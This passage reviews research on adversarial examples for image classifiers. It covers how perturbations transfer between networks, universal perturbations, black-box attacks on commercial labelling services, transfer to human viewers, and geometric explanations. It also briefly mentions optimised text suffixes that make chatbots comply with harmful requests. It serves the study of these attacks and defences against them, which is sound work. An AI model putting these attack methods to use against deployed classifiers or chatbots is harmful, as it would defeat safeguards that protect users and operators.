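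MNIST is an easy dataset with ten classes, so these results left open whether adversarial examples transfer between large networks that classify photographs. Liu and colleagues tested this with five ImageNet networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They made untargeted adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the other four. Depending on the pair of networks, 61% to 95% of the examples fooled the second network. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 14% to 33% of the images, so most of the effect came from the direction of the perturbations.

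However, these perturbations were large, with a root mean square size of about 23 brightness levels out of 255. By comparison, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16 limits this measure to at most 16, and the $\ell_2$ budget of 2,000 in the universal perturbation experiments corresponds to about 5. When Liu and colleagues made perturbations with a root mean square size between 1.2 and 1.6, these still fooled the surrogate every time but fooled the victim on only 0% to 16% of the images, so a transfer rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation size.

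Liu and colleagues also found that a ResNet was not clearly a better surrogate for another ResNet than VGG-16 was. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports the opposite for examples made with I-FGSM. Transfer was close to 100% between networks of the same architecture but different depth, and could be much lower between architectures. This larger comparison is better evidence. The gaps that Liu and colleagues measured are often only a few percentage points, too small to measure reliably with 100 images, and their large perturbations may hide differences that smaller ones would show.

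In 2017, Yuan and colleagues knew of no method for transferring adversarial images to a different task, such as from finding objects in a picture to outlining them pixel by pixel. A 2023 survey by Gu and colleagues covers research on transfer across tasks. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) tests an intermediate case, in which the attacked model also classifies images but was trained on different images and labels. The perturbations came from an attack trained on four ImageNet networks and changed no pixel value by more than 10 levels. Under this attack, accuracy was 29.15% for a classifier of bird species, 36.87% for a classifier of aircraft and 85.85% for a classifier of house-number digits. The classifiers would have made some of these errors anyway, so the attack caused errors on at most about 14% of the house numbers. It may have worked less well on digits because its perturbations were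 learned from photographs of animals and objects.

### Targeted attacks and several surrogates

Liu and colleagues also tested targeted attacks. For each of their 100 photographs, they chose a target label far in meaning from the true one. Every targeted example made the surrogate output the target label, but the other networks did so for only 0% to 4% of them. With larger perturbations, of root mean square size about 31, the rate still never exceeded 5%.

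Their solution was to attack several surrogates together. For $k$ surrogates, the attacker looks for the perturbed image $x'$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, F_i(x')_t,$$

where $F_i(x')_t$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the target label $t$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights this is simply the average probability of the target label. The idea is that a change that works on several models is more likely to work on another.

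Liu and colleagues used four of their networks as surrogates and the remaining one as the victim, rotating through all the networks. The held-out network now gave the target label for 11% to 46% of the images. These perturbations had a root mean square size of about 30, nearly the same as the single-surrogate perturbations that almost never worked, so size does not explain the gain. The rate was highest for the three ResNets, at 38% to 46%, and each of them had the other two among its surrogates. It was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. Untargeted examples made the same way fooled the held-out network 94% to 100% of the time, with smaller perturbations than before.

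The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large comparison of networks as showing that targeted examples do not transfer between architectures. That fits the results with one surrogate but is too strong as a general statement. When an untargeted example made on VGG-16 fooled two networks, they gave it the same wrong label in 12% to 40% of cases, far more often than chance would produce among 999 wrong labels. An attacker with one surrogate can often cause the same mistake in two models but can seldom choose what the wrong label will be.

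### Attacks on hosted classifiers

Papernot and colleagues also used transfer for black-box attacks on machine-learning services from Amazon and Google. They uploaded the MNIST training digits, and each service trained a classifier by a method it did not disclose in the interface. The researchers then attacked each classifier, seeing only the labels it returned.

The attackers began with 100 images of digits and asked the victim classifier to label them. They trained a surrogate on the answers, moved each image a short way along the surrogate's gradient to make a new one, and asked the victim to label the new images. Each round doubled the number of images, so three rounds took 800 queries. They then used FGSM on the surrogate to make 10,000 adversarial examples, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. When the surrogate was a logistic regression model, the Amazon classifier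 misclassified 96.19% of these examples and the Google classifier misclassified 88.94%.

Both classifiers had an accuracy of about 92% on clean digits, so these figures include some ordinary errors, but correcting for them makes little difference. Even if every digit that each classifier originally got wrong stayed wrong, the attack must have fooled Amazon's on almost 96% of the digits it had got right, and Google's on about 88%.

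A more serious limitation is that the attackers' setup had much in common with the victim models. Papernot and colleagues later learned from Amazon's documentation that its service uses logistic regression, the same technique as their best surrogate and the one most vulnerable to transfer. When they used a deep network as the surrogate, with the same 800 queries, the rate on Amazon fell to 87.44%. They had also supplied the victim models' training data themselves.

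Liu and colleagues sent adversarial photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels, and without querying it to train a surrogate. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content to 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 alone and to 76% of those made on four networks together. It gave labels close to the target less often, to 2% and 18% respectively. For a photograph of a rosehip perturbed towards "stupa", a Buddhist monument, it returned labels such as "Buddha" and "temple".

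Because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, the researchers had to judge which answers were wrong and which were close to the target. The 76% is stronger evidence for untargeted transfer to an unknown commercial system than the 18% is for targeted transfer, because the targeted result depends more on judging closeness. Each percentage is also based on only 100 images.

### Why transfer can be asymmetric

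The transfer rate from $f$ to $g$ can differ greatly from the rate from $g$ to $f$. Szegedy and colleagues compared two linear classifiers that differed only in weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Examples made on the classifier with the stronger penalty fooled the other classifier 87.1% of the time. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 11.7%, barely above the victim's 10% error rate on clean digits.

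Much of this gap probably comes from the size of the perturbations. The smallest perturbations that fooled the classifier with the stronger penalty were larger (0.1 on average, against 0.062). If one model's boundary is 2 units away and the other's is 3, a perturbation just large enough to cross the farther boundary also crosses the nearer one, but the reverse isn't true.

Asymmetry can also arise when both attacks have the same budget. Let $g$ be the linear cat-or-dog model from earlier, whose score falls by 1 when the attacker changes each of its 10,000 inputs by 0.01. Model $f$ has the same weights as $g$ on 5,000 of these inputs and zero weight on the rest, so the same budget lowers its score by only 0.5. A cat picture scores 0.4 on $f$ and 0.7 on $g$, and a model is fooled if its score falls below zero.

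| Attack computed on | Inputs changed | Score on $f$ | Score on $g$ | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 5,000 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | $f$ only |
| $g$ | 10,000 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 | both |

The attack on $f$ leaves half of the inputs that $g$ uses unchanged, because changing them would not affect $f$. The attack on $g$ changes every input that $f$ uses.

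*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) makes a related argument about models that agree on the training images but have gradients of different lengths. The same small perturbation lowers the correct class's score more in the model with the longer gradient, so the paper treats similar gradient lengths as necessary for symmetric transfer, though perhaps not sufficient. This assumes that the models start with similar scores, since a model whose gradient is twice as long is no easier to fool if its lead for the correct class is also twice as large.

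Transfer is asymmetric between large networks too. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that examples made on VGG-16 transfer very well to Inception-v2, while examples made on Inception-v2 transfer poorly to VGG networks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that large models made worse surrogates than small ones when both were accurate. A transfer rate therefore needs to specify which model the examples were made on and which they were tested on, because a single number for a pair of models would hide such differences.

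### Transfer to people

The most distant victim researchers have tried is a human viewer. This case strains the definition of an adversarial example, because people supply the true labels of photographs. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) therefore takes the true label from the unperturbed picture and assumes that the perturbation is too small to change it. A viewer is counted as mistaken if they disagree with that label after seeing the perturbed picture briefly.

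The researchers used ten ImageNet networks as surrogates and added a layer to each that blurred the picture toward its edges, as human vision does. The targeted perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels, enough to be visible, and the researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on at most 1.5% of the images.

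People made more mistakes with the normal perturbation than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in the error rate. The same images fooled the two test networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

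A perturbation could cause such errors by covering up important parts of the animal. In a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people still made slightly more errors with the adversarial images than with the controls (13.5% against 8.9%), and they accept that this may explain part of the original result. Elsayed and colleagues had a better test of whether the perturbation carries information about its target. They showed people a picture of neither animal, such as an aeroplane, perturbed it towards "cat" or "dog", and offered only those two answers. People chose the target more often than chance in all three groups of pictures.

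Forced-choice results can also mislead, because people can guess from superficial cues. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often identify the label a network gave an adversarial image, though many of its images were visibly altered. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, reporting that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance when it controlled for the choice of images and possible answers.

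Veerabadran and colleagues' later experiments are less open to this objection. In one, about 390 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. The picture might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards another class. In some blocks the researchers asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like the other class. A general preference for the clearer or stranger picture could not produce the right answer to both questions. People's choices still matched the networks' outputs more often than chance, by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points over perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels.

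With a perturbation budget of 2 levels, people chose the option the perturbation favored on 52% of trials, and a network not used as a surrogate did so on 85.3%. If each choice was either determined by the perturbation or random with even odds, the perturbation determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

These later experiments show that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as the networks, but they do not show transfer as defined here, because a person can choose the more cat-like of two omelettes without mistaking either for a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single adversarial images directly, participants made relatively few errors, even with perturbations of 16 levels. The brief-viewing experiment did find that misclassification increased, but it used larger perturbations, of up to 32 levels.

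## How the two properties differ and how their names get mixed

Universality means that a perturbation keeps fooling the same model when added to different inputs, while transferability means that an unchanged adversarial example also fools a different model.

Scored by label changes, the two rates are

$$U=\mathbb{P}_x\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T=\mathbb{P}_x\big(g(x+v_f(x))\neq g(x)\big).$$

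In $U$, the vector $v$ is the same for every image, whereas in $T$ the vector $v_f(x)$ comes from the surrogate $f$ and changes with the image. Papernot and colleagues show this dependence by writing the perturbation as $\delta_x$. Because both rates average over images, it is easy to misread a high $T$ as evidence that one perturbation works on many images.

Suppose an attacker uses model A and a picture of a cat to make four different perturbations. The attacker adds each one to pictures of a cat, a bus and a cup, then runs models A and B on the resulting images.

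| Perturbation | Pictures that fool A | Pictures that fool B | Universal for A? | Does the cat example transfer to B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | cat, bus, cup | cat, bus, cup | yes | yes |
| q | cat, bus, cup | none | yes | no |
| r | cat | cat | no | yes |
| s | cat | none | no | no |

Suppose the attacker makes a separate perturbation like r for each picture, and each one fools both models only on its own picture. The transfer rate is 3 out of 3, but each perturbation has a fooling rate of only 1 out of 3. With 1,000 pictures, the transfer rate could still be 100% while each perturbation fooled the models on only 0.1% of them.

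In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) trained a network that computes a separate perturbation for each image, using one image classifier as the surrogate. The surrogate misclassified 2,336 of 9,085 perturbed images. Eight other classifiers, four of them with a different architecture, each misclassified between 73% and 91% of those 2,336. Some of these errors are ordinary, since the surrogate already misclassified about 690 of the clean images. But the perturbations also lowered the eight classifiers' accuracy by 25 to 56 percentage points, so they caused most of the effect. This is strong transfer, but because each image had its own perturbation, it is not evidence that any single perturbation would work on most images.

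### Neither property implies the other

The perturbations in that example were not universal, but some other vector might have been. To show that transfer does not even guarantee that a universal perturbation exists, take a linear classifier that answers "cat" when the score $s(x)=w^\top x+b$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Adding a fixed $v$ gives

$$s(x+v)=s(x)+w^\top v,$$

and the last term is the same number for every image. If it is negative, every score falls, so some cats may become dogs but no dog can become a cat. If the classifier labels half of the images "cat", no single vector can change more than half of the labels, whatever the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, point out this limit. For linear classifiers they therefore study universal directions, which count an image as fooled if either $v$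 or $-v$ changes its label. One direction can fool such a classifier on every image.

An attacker who can choose the perturbation's sign separately for each image has no such limit. In the earlier model with 10,000 inputs, changing each input by 0.01 moves the score by 1, so the attacker can flip the classification of every image that scores between −1 and 1. An exact copy of the model gives each image the same score as the original does, so all of these adversarial examples transfer to it. Yet neither model has a single perturbation that works on more than half of the images.

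A copy is easy to fool, but the argument also holds for models that aren't copies. In a second model where three quarters of the weights have the same signs as in the first, the same changes move the score by 0.5. If the two models agree on the labels and every picture scores between −0.5 and 0.5 on both, the transfer rate is again 100%.

The limit of one half applies only to two classes. In a linear classifier with more classes, a fixed perturbation shifts each class's score by a fixed amount, so images already assigned to the class whose score rises most stay in that class. With $L$ equally common classes, the fooling rate is therefore at most $1-1/L$, or 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. The cat-and-dog example settles the logical point, but it gives no reason to expect ImageNet networks to lack universal perturbations.

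Conversely, a perturbation can be universal for one classifier without transferring to another. Suppose two accurate classifiers, $f$ and $g$, sort photographs into ten equally common classes. Classifier $f$ uses the whole photograph, while $g$ crops off the border first. The bird pictures in $f$'s training set came from an agency that prints a faint watermark in the border, and $f$ has learned to label any photograph with that watermark "bird". An attacker who adds the watermark to every photograph changes 90% of $f$'s labels. The cropped photographs that $g$ classifies are unchanged, so its fooling rate is zero.

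*Off the Rails* (2026) comes close to this case with real systems. It attacks four driving planners, models that turn camera images into a path for the car. For each planner, the researchers optimised one perturbation over many driving scenes, added it to every frame from one camera, and then tried it unchanged on the other three planners. The perturbations hardly transferred between families of planner, and only partly within one family. Each planner crops, stitches and resizes the camera images in its own way, which may explain part of the failure, much as the cropped border does for $g$.

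### What authors mean by each name

The names were already being confused before universal perturbations were introduced. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal", meaning that the examples still work when the model or training set changes. They called these two findings "cross model generalization" and "cross training-set generalization", but most researchers would now call both transferability.

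In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave "universal" its present meaning and stressed that it differed from what Szegedy and colleagues had studied. They also tested their perturbations on other networks, under the heading "cross-model universality", and described them as, to some extent, "doubly universal", across images and across networks. That description fits some perturbations better than others. The one made on VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on the five other networks, but the one made on GoogLeNet changed fewer than half on every other network.

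Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also use the heading "Cross-Model Universality", but for perturbations that differ from image to image. They explain this in the text, but someone who searches for the phrase will find both a 2016 experiment with one perturbation per network and a 2026 experiment with one per image.

Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, call both properties "universal" and distinguish them only by the noun that follows. A universal adversarial perturbation is one change that fools one classifier on many inputs, while a universal adversarial example is one altered input that fools every classifier in a set. In simulations, they found altered images of digits that fooled all eight of their quantum classifiers. In a separate task with physical data, 37% of the test inputs could become universal adversarial examples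 for sets of three classifiers.

Gong and Deng's looser formal definition counts an input if, for each classifier in the set, some point within the budget fools that classifier, even if the points differ. An image would qualify if it had to be changed in one direction to fool one classifier and in the opposite direction to fool another, even though no single altered version fools both. Their theorem about sets of classifiers uses this definition, so the evidence that a single altered input can fool a whole set comes from their simulations.

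They also use "transferability" as a separate term for the case where the attacker knows only one classifier in the set. Fewer inputs fool the whole set in that case than when the attacker knows every classifier. *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) does not make this distinction. Its method computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model and uses them against an unknown one, although its title suggests one perturbation for many satellite images.

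Other authors use "transfer" to cover universality as well. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes universal perturbations as a sign that adversarial examples also "transfer across samples of data". Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, call universality "cross-data transferability". They attack CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and use "super transferability" for the ability of a single perturbation to work across images, datasets, models and tasks at once.

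The terms are harder to apply to models that take both images and text, because either part of the input can change. *GhostPrompt* (2026) classifies universal image perturbations under "cross-input transferability". It distinguishes them from "cross-prompt" attacks, in which one altered image must work with many texts, and from its own attack, in which one text must work with many images.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) study strings of text that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make a chatbot comply. They use "intra-model transfer" to mean that a string optimised for one request also works for others on the same model, which is the counterpart of universality. "Inter-model transfer" means that the string works on a different model. Their introduction limits this to the same request,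 but their definition also allows a new one, so both the request and the model may change.

Some of these terms look alike but mean different things. Papernot and colleagues use "intra-technique transferability" to mean transfer between two models trained with the same learning technique, so unlike intra-model transfer, it always involves a second model. Huang and colleagues' "cross-data" refers to new images, while Wang and colleagues' "cross-dataset" transfer refers to a victim model trained on different data.

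A few works merge the two properties. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes universal perturbations as misleading "multiple inputs and models". Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, treat "good transferability" as part of universality. A perturbation that fooled one face-recognition system on every photograph but fooled no other system would be universal under the standard definition but not in their usage.

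*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes universality from transferability in attacks on models that analyse images of tissue. To test universality, the researchers applied a perturbation to a dataset they had not used to make it, and accuracy fell by about 20% on all the models. To test transferability, they made perturbations on some models and tried them on others.

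| Term | Used by | What changes | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "somewhat universal" | Szegedy and colleagues | model | transferable |
| "doubly universal" | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | input and model | universal and transferable |
| "cross-model universality" | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | model | transferability |
| "universal adversarial example" | Gong and Deng | model | example that fools every model in a set |
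| "cross-data transferability" | Huang and colleagues | input | universality |
| "super transferability" | Huang and colleagues | input, dataset, model and task | universality and transferability, across datasets and tasks |
| "cross-input transferability" | *GhostPrompt* | input | universality |
| "intra-model transfer" | Ball and colleagues | input | closest to universality |
| "inter-model transfer" | Ball and colleagues | model, sometimes also input | transferability |
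| "cross-technique transferability" | Papernot and colleagues | model | transferability |

### One concept or two

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Boundaries* for a single concept that covers both properties. They call an attack transferable if it works beyond its initial target, and distinguish six ways the new target can differ: instance, domain, modality, model, task and hardware. Under this definition, universal perturbations are "cross-instance" attacks and ordinary transfer is "cross-model".

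The mathematics gives this view some support. An attacker with $n$ images and $k$ surrogate models can look for the $v$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} J(\theta_j,\,x_i+v,\,y_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ stands for the parameters of surrogate $j$. With one image and one surrogate, this is an ordinary image-specific attack. With many images and one surrogate, it is the standard problem for universal perturbations. With one image and several surrogates, it is an attack on an ensemble. Huang and colleagues average over images and surrogates together, though with a different loss. In all of these cases the attacker fits $v$ to a sample and hopes that it also works outside the sample.

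"Generalisation beyond what the attacker optimised on" describes transfer exactly, because success on a model that the attacker optimised on is not transfer. It fits universality less well, because the definition of a universal perturbation places no condition on how the attacker found it. A random vector that happened to change 90% of the labels would be universal. *Beyond Boundaries* describes a cross-instance attack as one made for a specific instance that then works on others, whereas the 2016 algorithm fits each perturbation to 10,000 images from the start.

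Huang and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they say that sample-specific perturbations cannot transfer across data because they are tailored to individual samples. In the linear example, the perturbation for one cat picture also works on many others. The definition of an image-specific perturbation does not determine how well it works on other images, so this has to be measured for each model.

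The main reason to distinguish the two properties is that they help different attackers. Someone who sticks a transparent film over a camera lens has to choose the pattern before the camera takes any pictures, so they need universality. Someone who wants to get one photograph past an unknown upload filter needs transferability, and can spend as long as they like on that photograph. NIST lists universal attacks under white-box attacks and gives transferability its own heading, as a method for attackers with restricted knowledge. The division isn't perfect because, as NIST notes, universal perturbations can also transfer. Some attackers need both properties. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who attaches a patch to a roadside structure without knowing which model the passing cars use.

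Researchers also measure the two properties differently. To test universality, they can draw images at random from a large collection, so "most images" has a clear meaning. They have no such population of models to sample, so transfer experiments typically use a handful of available networks, and "most models" means little without a list of the networks tested.

A defence against one property can also leave the other intact. Yuan and colleagues treat hindering transfer as a defence in its own right, since it would stop attackers who depend on a surrogate model. But it would not stop a universal perturbation that an attacker computed on the victim model. Conversely, a filter that recognises one known universal pattern would miss image-specific perturbations, whichever model they came from.

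Treating universality and transferability as one concept is useful for designing attacks, because it suggests averaging over whatever will change, but it makes reported results ambiguous. A "transfer rate of 80%" could mean that one perturbation works on 80% of new images, or that 80% of adversarial examples, each with its own perturbation, fool a second model.

### Whether these are the central properties

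Lists of the main properties of adversarial examples don't agree on universality and transferability. Szegedy and colleagues named three properties in 2013: the examples are hard to tell from the originals, they work on other models, and they work on models trained on other data. *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges* (2018) also names three: transferability, the use of adversarial examples to improve training, and "adversarial instability", meaning that shifting, rotating or relighting an example easily destroys its effect. It leaves out universality, although it appeared two years after the first universal perturbations. It also says that examples fool a second model with a similar probability. That claim is too strong, because targeted examples made on one ImageNet network rarely worked on another.

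Vakhshiteh and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows, whether the attack is targeted, whether it transfers, and whether the perturbation is image-specific or universal. In this scheme, universality is an option for the attacker, and they note that most attacks use image-specific perturbations instead. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, by contrast, calls universality "a fundamental property of adversarial examples". That is hard to defend, because an ordinary adversarial example contains a perturbation made for one image. It is more accurate to say that many networks have universal perturbations. Accordingly, researchers usually apply "universal" to perturbations and "transferable" to examples.

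Imperceptibility, targeting and survival in the physical world are arguably at least as central. NIST describes printed spectacle frames that fooled face-recognition systems, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs under varying conditions. These attacks show that the instability in the 2018 list is not inevitable. An attacker can optimise a perturbation to survive changes in angle and lighting, just as they can optimise it to work on more images or models.

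Universality and transferability may have become the usual pair because both have to be tested after the perturbation is made. The attacker settles the imperceptibility limit and the target label before the attack begins, but researchers have to test whether the finished perturbation works on a new image (universality) or a new model (transferability). Besides the perturbation, a digital attack needs only an image and a model, so changing one at a time leads to these two questions. In a physical attack, the camera's view of the object can also change.

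Both properties surprised the researchers who found them. Szegedy and colleagues had thought it natural to expect that the exact perturbations would be a chance result of a particular training run, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the existence of universal perturbations surprising. Universality lets an attacker avoid computing a new perturbation for every image, and transferability lets an attacker fool a model without access to it.

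Universality and transferability matter less in the few attacks that researchers have caught in use. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring, not by optimisation. The study would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have marked it as uncertain.

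## Causes of universal perturbations, later methods and defences

Researchers have explored two explanations for why a single vector can push most images across the decision boundary. The boundary may have similar features near many images, and the perturbation may have properties that make it effective regardless of the image. There is evidence for both.

### Normals that lie close together

The shortest vector from an image $x$ to the boundary, $r(x)$, is normal to the boundary. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random vector typically has $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any given normal. With 150,528 values per image, a random vector must therefore be roughly 388 times as long as $r(x)$ to reach the boundary. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random vector needs a length of about 20,000 to fool a network on most ImageNet photographs, which implies that the boundary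 is about 50 from an image. Their universal perturbations had a length of 2,000. They argued that if the boundary's orientation near one image were unrelated to its orientation near another, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as a random one.

To look for a shared orientation, they computed $r(x)$ for many validation images on the network CaffeNet, scaled each vector to length 1 and used the vectors as the columns of a matrix. They then computed the matrix's singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the columns they account for, and its singular values, which measure that amount. For a linear classifier with two classes, all normals are parallel, so a single direction accounts for all of them. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random columns fell slowly, so most normals lie close to a subspace with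 far fewer dimensions than the image space.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to compute the subspace. It fooled the network on about 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn from the whole space. The sum of many image-specific perturbations fooled the network far less often than a universal perturbation of comparable length.

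A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If all normals lay in the 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector of length 2,000 from that subspace would typically have a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along each normal. This is four times the distance to the boundary, but the component points away from the boundary for half of the images, so the vector would cross it for about 40% of them. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation treats all images as equally far from the boundary. On the same assumption, random vectors from the whole space would fool the network on almost no images, rather than the observed 10%.

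In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem. They measured length in units of the distance to the boundary, taken to be 1 for every image, and assumed that the boundary near each image is flat. Suppose a subspace of $m$ dimensions contains at least a share $1-\eta$ of the length of almost every normal. Then there is a vector $v$ with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta(1-\eta)}$$

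such that adding either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of the images. (Here $e$ is the constant 2.718.) The bound grows with $\sqrt{m}$, not $\sqrt{d}$. For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, the normals span only $L-1$ dimensions, so small universal directions always exist.

The theorem is too weak to explain the universal perturbations found in deep networks. With $m=100$, $\eta=0$ and $\delta=0.2$, the bound is 82 times the distance to the boundary, whereas the real perturbations were about 40 times that distance and used only one sign. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add that the normals of deep networks usually span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound even larger.

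### Boundaries that curve around the images

Assuming that decision boundaries are flat leaves out one way a perturbation can move an image into another class. An image 1 unit from a flat boundary never crosses it by moving parallel to it. If the boundary is instead a circle of radius 50 that encloses the image, a sideways move in either direction crosses it after about 10 units. A boundary that bends around an image's own region like this is positively curved.

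The second theorem in the 2017 analysis uses this effect. It makes no assumption about the normals. Instead it assumes that a quadratic surface bounds the region around each image, and that there is a subspace of $m$ dimensions in which the boundary curves positively along most directions. More exactly, for almost every image, at least a share $1-\beta$ of the directions in the subspace must have a curvature of at least $\kappa$. Then some vector $v$ with

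$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of the images. With $\kappa=0.01$, $m=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is about 34 times the distance to the boundary. The proof draws $v$ at random from the subspace, so it also gives a recipe for making universal perturbations.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small network trained on the ten-class image collection CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the boundary bends there. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. The boundary also curved positively on average along these directions near validation images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these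 directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images, though they were only a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool it on most images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network less often.

The researchers also plotted slices of the boundary for LeNet and CaffeNet. The original algorithm has no curvature term, yet the boundary was strongly curved in the direction of the perturbations it had found and almost flat in random directions. This supports the curvature account on ImageNet, though a few plotted slices are weaker evidence than the fooling rates on LeNet. On LeNet, the researchers measured average curvature, while the theorem requires a minimum curvature along most directions at almost every image.

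*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that an image's distance to the decision boundary determines how easily it is misclassified, so curvature alone does not make a classifier easy to fool. In neural networks, however, the strongly curved directions tend to be the vulnerable ones, and universal perturbations have most of their squared length in the strongly curved directions that images share. Piecewise linear networks have zero second derivatives within each piece, so "curvature" can only describe their boundaries on a scale larger than the pieces.

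### The perturbation as a feature and the image as noise

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) explain universal perturbations by asking whether a network's output for a perturbed image depends more on the image or on the perturbation. Their explanation, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, does not use the shape of the decision boundary. They fed the network VGG-19 the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded the logits, which are the raw class scores before the softmax (1,000 of them for an ImageNet network). They then computed the Pearson correlation between the logits for the sum and the logits for each part. A correlation of 1 means the two lists of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

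They checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation. In one example, the network labelled the sum "wood rabbit", and the correlations were 0.88 for the photograph with that label and 0.19 for the other.

They then tried a photograph with different kinds of perturbation:

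- With random noise of standard deviation 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale, the logits for the sum still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean photograph.
- With a universal perturbation targeted at "sea lion", the correlation with the clean photograph fell to nearly 0, and the correlation with the perturbation was higher.
- An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the photograph, but less clearly.
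- With an image-specific perturbation, the photograph outweighed the perturbation, even though the network got the label wrong.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a universal perturbation contains its own features and that the image acts as noise to them. An image-specific perturbation forms its features only in combination with its image. This fits the earlier finding that networks confidently assign a universal perturbation to its dominant class even when it is shown without an image.

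If the images are only background noise, as their account holds, an attacker should also be able to compute a targeted perturbation with photographs unrelated to the network's training set. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations for eight target classes with photographs from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes), VOC (objects) and Places365 (places). On GoogLeNet, the average share of ImageNet test images that received the target label was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four collections, so the content of the photographs hardly mattered. However, plain white images and random noise gave worse results than photographs, which counts against treating the photographs purely as noise.

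Here, "features" means patterns that this particular network responds to. Park and colleagues' experiment suggests that universal perturbations carry little information about what the classes look like in real images.

The geometric and feature accounts mostly describe the same facts in different terms. In a linear model with two classes, the weight vector is both the normal to the boundary near every image and the pattern the score responds to. In a deep network, if a pattern raises one class's score on nearly every image, the boundary is also close to nearly every image in that direction. Zhang and colleagues report that Jetley, Lord and Torr connected the two accounts in 2018 by arguing that universal perturbations act like class features because they exploit strongly curved directions.

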